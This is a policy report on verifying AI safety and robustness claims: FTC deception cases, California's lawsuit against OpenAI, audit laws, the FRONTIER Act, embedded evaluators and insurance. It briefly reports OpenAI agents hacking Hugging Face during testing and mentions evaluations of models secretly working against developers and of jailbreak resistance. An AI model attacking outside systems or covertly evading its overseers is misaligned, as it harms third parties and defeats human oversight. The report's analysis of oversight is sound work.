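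IntelliVision is a partial exception, because the FTC challenged its claim about photos and videos for lack of evidence, without needing to cite a break-in. This method works best when a seller has little evidence. A developer that has watched 3,000 amateurs fail to jailbreak its model has some, and the FTC would have to argue that experts consider it inadequate. Sellers can also avoid the problem by using vaguer words such as "secure" and "robust", which commit them to very little, instead of terms like "end-to-end", which has a technical meaning that Zoom's system contradicted.

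Penalties are often small even when the FTC wins. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's usual means of recovering customers' money. A company that later violates an FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI followed the same sequence of claim, break-in and prosecution. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company had assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked that assurance before the July attack.

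California sued OpenAI under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. It also wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

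The FTC is also investigating several AI companies for possible deception, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson opposes new regulations that would shield large companies from competition but has promised to enforce existing law strictly.

California has a more specific law, SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If Grigg is right that sellers often don't know how strong their products are, a developer that sincerely overestimates its safeguards may escape liability under this exception. The FTC's rule requires sellers to have evidence even for claims they sincerely believe.

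### Checks required in advance

The table compares the main measures as of early December 2026. "Frontier" developers are those that train the largest models, which the American measures generally define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| Measure | Who is checked | By whom | On what | Timing and highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Usually the maker; outside bodies for some riskier products | Security, updates, handling of flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027; €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
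| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually the provider; outside bodies for some systems | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products; €15 million or 3% |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Severe risks and safeguards | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; €15 million or 3% |
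| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No compulsory outside auditor | Published risk plan, reports on models and incidents | January 2026; $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state agency | Standards and registration | Signed in September 2026; unregistered auditors may not offer audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | An independent auditor | Compliance with the act, including a published risk plan | Enacted in 2026, with annual audits |
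| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A state office, with no compulsory outside auditor | Published risk plan, incident reports | 1 January 2027; $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Large and very large frontier developers | A yearly auditor; for the largest, also a licensed verifier | Whether the company follows its risk plan, and whether the plan is adequate | Not law; $1 million per violation per day |
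| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An external auditor | Internal safety controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026; no penalty |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most makers will assess for themselves whether their products comply. Makers of password managers may do so only if they follow an approved European standard. Firewalls will need an outside assessment. The European Commission can require smart cards and hardware security modules to have a European certificate. All makers will have to sell their products without known exploitable flaws and normally provide updates for at least five years.

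Under the act's reporting rule, which already applies, makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. Estonia would probably not have received an earlier warning about ROCA under this rule, because researchers found that flaw and nobody was known to be exploiting it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal standard of robustness for AI. Systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must resist attempts to change their behaviour through poisoned training data or inputs chosen to cause mistakes. But the article requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves the details to technical standards. Those standards were late, which was a main reason the EU decided in July 2026 to postpone the requirements. They had been due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk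 systems and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories whose models could cause severe harm on a large scale agree to bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance another way.

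California's legislators originally wanted SB 53 to require audits starting in 2030, but dropped them to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the power to check it. Without audits, the state has to rely largely on company documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

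Illinois requires a yearly audit. California's two newer laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 directs a state agency to develop standards with working groups and that AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law.

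### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, an auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own published risk plan. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether the plan was good enough. Audits often fail to separate these two questions. Without the second check, a company could write an undemanding plan and pass every audit, much as a smart-card maker can write a narrow security target. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the bill's arrangement because it avoids fixing technical standards in law.

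It would be difficult for the IVO to judge whether a developer's precautions are acceptable, though. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how many deaths a new medicine would be worth is not an engineering question. The bill would leave that decision to the IVO, a private company chosen by the developer.

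An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per day for each violation.

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the present Congress does not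 pass the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities.

The only national commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and give the reports to an independent board committee.

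CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signers agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and said they would aim for the committee to meet by 31 January. The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own. But the FTC has long prosecuted companies that break their published privacy promises, and it could try the same argument against a company that announced an audit and never held one.

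### Private verifiers and the credit-rating problem

The idea of licensed private verifiers is older than the FRONTIER Act. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023. The non-profit Fathom has promoted a similar plan in state legislatures. Under both plans, the government sets the safety level developers must meet and licenses private organisations to check that they do. Developers choose among the verifiers, which compete to find better and cheaper tests. A verifier that lets unsafe products through can lose its licence.

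Supporters think private firms can hire experts and change their methods faster than a government department can. The slow Orange Book evaluations support this view. Fathom's plan is voluntary and offers developers some legal protection as an incentive, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers would also keep factual questions separate from political ones.

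In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the economist Keller Scholl rejects the plan. Before the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. Although the government had approved the agencies, a strict one would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum that the rules require and compete on speed and price. He adds that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

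Experts who studied vendor-paid security laboratories for years knew of none that had lost its licence, which supports Scholl. The AI market could be worse in one respect, because verifiers would have fewer clients. Rating agencies had many banks to serve, but the FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A verifier that offended one of these companies could lose a large part of its income.

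Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, says she already hears evaluators admit they are cautious "because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Developers would then no longer control evaluators' fees, but they could still refuse to let a critical evaluator return.

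Assigning auditors would solve that problem too. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the gain in honesty could be worth losing that competition. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year trial with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

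The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It also relied on technicians who could repeat a measurement. An AI verifier's finding that nobody could jailbreak a model is harder to repeat, because another team may be more skilled. But a regulator could send a second team and give more assignments to auditors whose findings that team confirmed, which would preserve some of the competition Scholl wants.

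Publishing an evaluator's work would let rivals and academics find mistakes in it. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to choose evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want several organisations to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish redacted audit reports, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on how independent the verifiers were.

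Evaluators can also raise money from donors. METR, for example, said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors can sustain a few organisations, but they may not want to pay for routine audits of rich companies indefinitely.

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing. He argues that outside organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill, introduced in November 2026 with a Republican colleague, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The deadline would prevent the delays of the Orange Book years, but an overworked agency might let models through unexamined.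 Some buyers might also distrust the agency's reviews because it had promoted Dual EC DRBG.

All these proposals depend on tests that may not be good enough yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still very hard to design a test that reliably measures what the assessor intends. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a researcher at the Center, also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment.

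A law could start by requiring auditors to check only whether a company ran the tests it described and published the unfavourable results. Auditors can confirm both from records, even if nobody can yet say how robust the model is.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers have also begun making their own arrangements for outside evaluation. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Both companies had to decide how much evaluators could see and publish.

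The first dispute was over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over this, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that a company's secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

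On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If they are afraid, evaluators will learn less from interviews, regardless of what their contracts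 allow.

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

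These projects allow much more time than METR's six days on site in the summer. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The projects also start earlier in a model's life. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development.

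The evaluators still have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if Apollo is contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee could hardly use that route to report a problem in confidence. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

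The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfied the weaker White House Accord.

Apollo Research did win the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can judge whether a clean result reflects only a narrow search. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had also proposed that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. A developer that must say in advance what its monitoring will catch makes a claim that evaluators can prove false.

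All these arrangements are voluntary. A company can decline to renew a contract when it ends, and Anthropic and OpenAI can choose friendlier evaluators next time without anyone's permission. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

### Warranties and insurance

A seller's promise to pay if its product fails is some evidence that the product works, because a seller that expected frequent failures could not afford to make it. In 2016 the security company SentinelOne began offering customers up to $1,000 for each computer hit by ransomware that its software failed to stop, capped at $1 million per company. Such a payment may still be far smaller than the loss, and the conditions can exclude customers who did not install or configure everything as instructed. A buyer should read the exclusions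 and compare the maximum payment with the likely damage before relying on the promise.

AI developers seldom promise much about robustness. Several will defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but their standard terms generally offer no compensation if somebody jailbreaks the model.

An insurer has a stronger reason than a vendor-paid laboratory to test a product carefully, because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. This is why fire insurers supported Underwriters' Laboratories. But they had records of many separate fires, whereas a new jailbreak could affect every customer of a model on the same day, and past losses are little help in predicting the next one. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. The same year, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI tools that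 perform worse than expected, through Armilla, a company that assesses the tools first. That cover mainly supports a claim about function. A policy that explicitly covers deliberate attacks would be better evidence of strength, depending on what tests the insurer ran before setting the price.
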